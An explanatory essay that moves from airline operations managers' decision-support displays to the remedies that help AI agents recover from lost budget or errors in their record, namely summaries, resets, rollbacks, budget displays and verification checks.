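Feigh and Pritchett tried to build a computer system that would suit a manager in more than one control mode. Between 2004 and 2006, they spent over 80 hours observing operations managers at four American airlines. The managers usually looked between 30 minutes and 6 hours ahead, but some problems, such as an emergency runway closure, needed an immediate decision. Optimisation software was available, but managers rarely used it because it often didn't suit routine tasks. Feigh and Pritchett found that most existing tools helped only with problems affecting a whole airport, region or airline, which were usually the slowest to resolve.

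They therefore designed a prototype with three settings:

| Control mode | Help the system should offer |
|---|---|
| Strategic | A comparison of many solutions, in which the manager decides how much weight to give to delays, aircraft use and other factors |
| Tactical | Support for the procedure, a warning when it no longer applies, and a check of the result |
| Opportunistic | The flight in most trouble, buttons to delay or cancel it with one click, and a warning if the solution fails a minimum requirement |

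There is no setting for scrambled control, because Feigh and Pritchett consider opportunistic control the lowest mode that such a system can support.

A display designed for strategic control can get in the way of someone in opportunistic control. The manager has to describe the problem to the software before it can calculate the best schedule, and then she has to check the answer. If this takes 8 minutes and the flight leaves in 5, she can't use the result and has lost time she needed for a cruder solution. The software also uses more factors than she can consider in a hurry, so she may reject a good solution because she doesn't understand it. A simple rule may serve her better. Feigh and Pritchett (2006), in *Design of Support Systems for Dynamic Decision Making in Airline Operations*, quote a conclusion by Johnson, Payne and Bettman that simple rules can be more accurate than a thorough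 method when time is limited.

A display designed for quick decisions also does harm when there is time to plan. A manager with three hours to prepare for a storm needs to compare plans for the whole fleet, but a screen that shows her the worst flight and a cancel button makes her more likely to deal with one flight at a time.

In *Incorporating multiple patterns of activity into the design of cognitive work support systems*, Feigh (2011) evaluated the prototype with experts. Their patterns of activity differed clearly between modes, and each design supported the mode it was meant for but disrupted work in the others. This is good evidence that matching the design to the mode affects how people work, but a manager who works more smoothly doesn't necessarily produce a better schedule.

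The plan was to let users choose the setting, because Feigh and Pritchett had found no observable sign that a computer could use to detect a person's mode. In the earlier experiment with students, for instance, the time between mouse clicks didn't predict it. But a person who overestimates how much time she has will probably choose the strategic setting and get the wrong kind of help. Choosing also takes a moment that she may not have, and she has to learn three displays instead of one.

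### What the remedies restore for an AI agent

An agent that has made a mistake may have too little budget left, a wrong statement in its record, or both. The usual remedies differ in which of these problems they address.

| Remedy | Lost budget | Errors in the record | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the record and continue | Frees room in the context window | Removes only what the summary omits | Computation for the summary, and lost detail |
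| Start a new agent with a handoff note | Frees nearly the whole window | Removes only what the note omits | The note must contain everything the new agent needs |
| Return to a saved state | Frees room if it shortens the record, but refunds no money | Removes them if the save came before the error | All work since the save |
| Check intermediate results | Uses some up, but may avoid a bigger loss | Finds them, so that the agent can correct them | Computation, and false alarms |
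| Show the remaining budget | Restores none, but corrects the agent's estimate | No effect | A few tokens per step, and a risk of stopping early |

### Restarting with a summary

*ReSum* (2025) shows most directly how a summary can make up for lost budget. The researchers ran a search agent with five context limits, up to 128,000 tokens. The ordinary version had to stop at the limit, while the other summarized its record and continued. The second version did better at every limit, especially the tighter ones.

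A shorter record can help even before an agent runs out of room. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, had GPT-5 enter 50 hotel receipts into Microsoft's accounting software. The agent had to split each bill into items until exactly $0.00 remained. They ran the whole set five times with each of three versions of the record:

| What the agent could read | Receipts completed | Tokens per completed receipt | Hours for all 50 |
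|---|---|---|---|
| The full record | 71.0% | 41,700 | 14.6 |
| The last five tool calls and their results | 79.0% | 13,600 | 5.4 |
| The last five, plus a short summary of slightly earlier ones | 91.6% | 12,100 | 5.8 |

(The tokens per receipt come from dividing total use by the number of completed receipts.)

The summary improved accuracy and still used far fewer resources than keeping everything. The task suits this remedy unusually well, though, because the accounting software always shows how much of the bill is left, so an agent that forgets what it did an hour ago can read the current state from the screen. An agent repairing a program may need to remember why it rejected an earlier solution, which the program won't show. Lodha and colleagues present their results as evidence about only one kind of office work.

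A poor summary can make an agent perform worse. On 40 computer tasks in *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), an agent scored 22.5 at baseline, 15.0 with a generic summary, and 20.0 with a summary guided by the researchers' own method. The differences are uncertain with so few tasks, but they give no reason to assume that any summary is better than none.

Choosing what to keep seems to work better than keeping the full record. *CarryOn* (2026) describes an unrelated system that selects parts of the record as the agent's needs change. Across three benchmarks and three models, agents completed 75.7% of tasks with this system and 62.4% with the full record.

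These averages don't show whether a summary frees an agent from an earlier mistake, and it could easily entrench the mistake instead. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) prints the instructions its agent receives after a reset. They describe the saved notes as containing all the critical information and add, "Trust it and continue forward without repeating completed work." This saves steps if the notes are right, but it also tells the agent to trust a wrong database name if the notes contain one.

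Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the full record outside the context window. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026), the agent continues from a summary but can search a complete log for anything the summary left out. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) similarly separates the agent's current interpretation from the evidence for it. Its system solved 86.9% of tasks on the first attempt, with 43% fewer tokens and 41% less time than the best-performing alternative. But an agent probably won't look up the evidence for a claim unless it has reason to doubt the claim.

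Writing summaries can also be expensive. In one comparison in *ContextWeaver* (2026), summaries cost an average of $0.48 per task, while the agent itself had a limit of $0.60. Since an agent with 80% more money might do better simply by trying more things, the researchers also ran an agent without these summaries and gave it the full $1.08. The cost is easier to recover in long tasks. The system in *Pack Light, CarryOn* at first cost more than it saved, but it broke even before turn 200 and was 34% cheaper by turn 500.

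Anthropic distinguishes summarising from a full reset, in which a new agent starts with an empty context window and a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. The empty window also removes the apparent lack of space that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurry. However, Anthropic warns that such fixes rest on assumptions about a model's weaknesses, which can stop being true as models improve. A developer could end up paying for resets that a newer model doesn't need.

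### Returning to a saved state

An agent can also go back to a point before things went wrong. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* describes how Anthropic had a coding agent work in separate sessions, making a little progress in each and leaving the code in a clean state. If a later session goes badly, the agent can return to that clean state.

In the phone experiment by Lim and colleagues, going back to the step before a known error helped the strongest general models little or not at all, but it helped two models specialised for operating screens a lot. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, since the researchers knew exactly which step to go back to.

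An agent that doesn't notice its mistake has no reason to return to an earlier save, and it may save the mistake too. Returning also discards good work. If an agent saves every 20 steps and notices an error immediately, it loses about 10 steps on average, and more if it notices late. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

The harness has to restore the record and the environment together. When Pakhomov and colleagues corrected only the record and left the wrong value in place, agents did worse than they did with the original record. If the harness restored only the files, the agent would read about changes that no longer exist.

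### Showing the budget and checking the work

Displaying the remaining budget takes little effort, and in the search experiments by Liu and colleagues it came with a small gain in accuracy. The display shows an agent how much it has left but not how much it will need, which models tend to underestimate. It also doesn't help an agent correct a wrong database name.

A check can catch the wrong name. InfoQ (2026) describes an Anthropic design in which one agent plans, another builds and a third evaluates the result. The evaluator should look at the database itself, because it may accept the same wrong name if it only reads the builder's notes. A correct finding can then help the builder. Pakhomov and colleagues' agents did better after a note that identified the error and gave the correct value.

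In tests by Lodha and colleagues, GPT-5 completed only 8% of the receipts alone, but 71% when a second model answered its questions and reminded it to verify its work. Most of that gain probably came from the answers rather than the reminders, since GPT-5 on its own sometimes stopped to ask a question and nobody replied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't stall this way and completed many receipts alone.

Every check uses up some of the budget that it is meant to protect. Suppose a check takes k steps, the work contains an error with probability p, the check finds a fraction d of errors, and finding one early saves L steps. Ignoring false alarms, the check saves steps on average if

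p × d × L > k

With invented values of k = 2, d = 0.8 and L = 20, the check saves more steps on average than it takes only if the chance of an error exceeds 12.5%. The check takes 2 steps, and it saves an average of 0.8 steps when the chance of an error is 5% and 3.2 steps when the chance is 20%.

The same calculation applies to an operator's time. She makes more errors when she hurries, so a check is likely to be worth more when she is most tempted to skip it, though she still needs enough time to carry it out and act on what she finds. But the calculation counts only lost steps or minutes, so a check before an action that can't be undone, such as deleting customer data, can be worthwhile even if errors are very rare.
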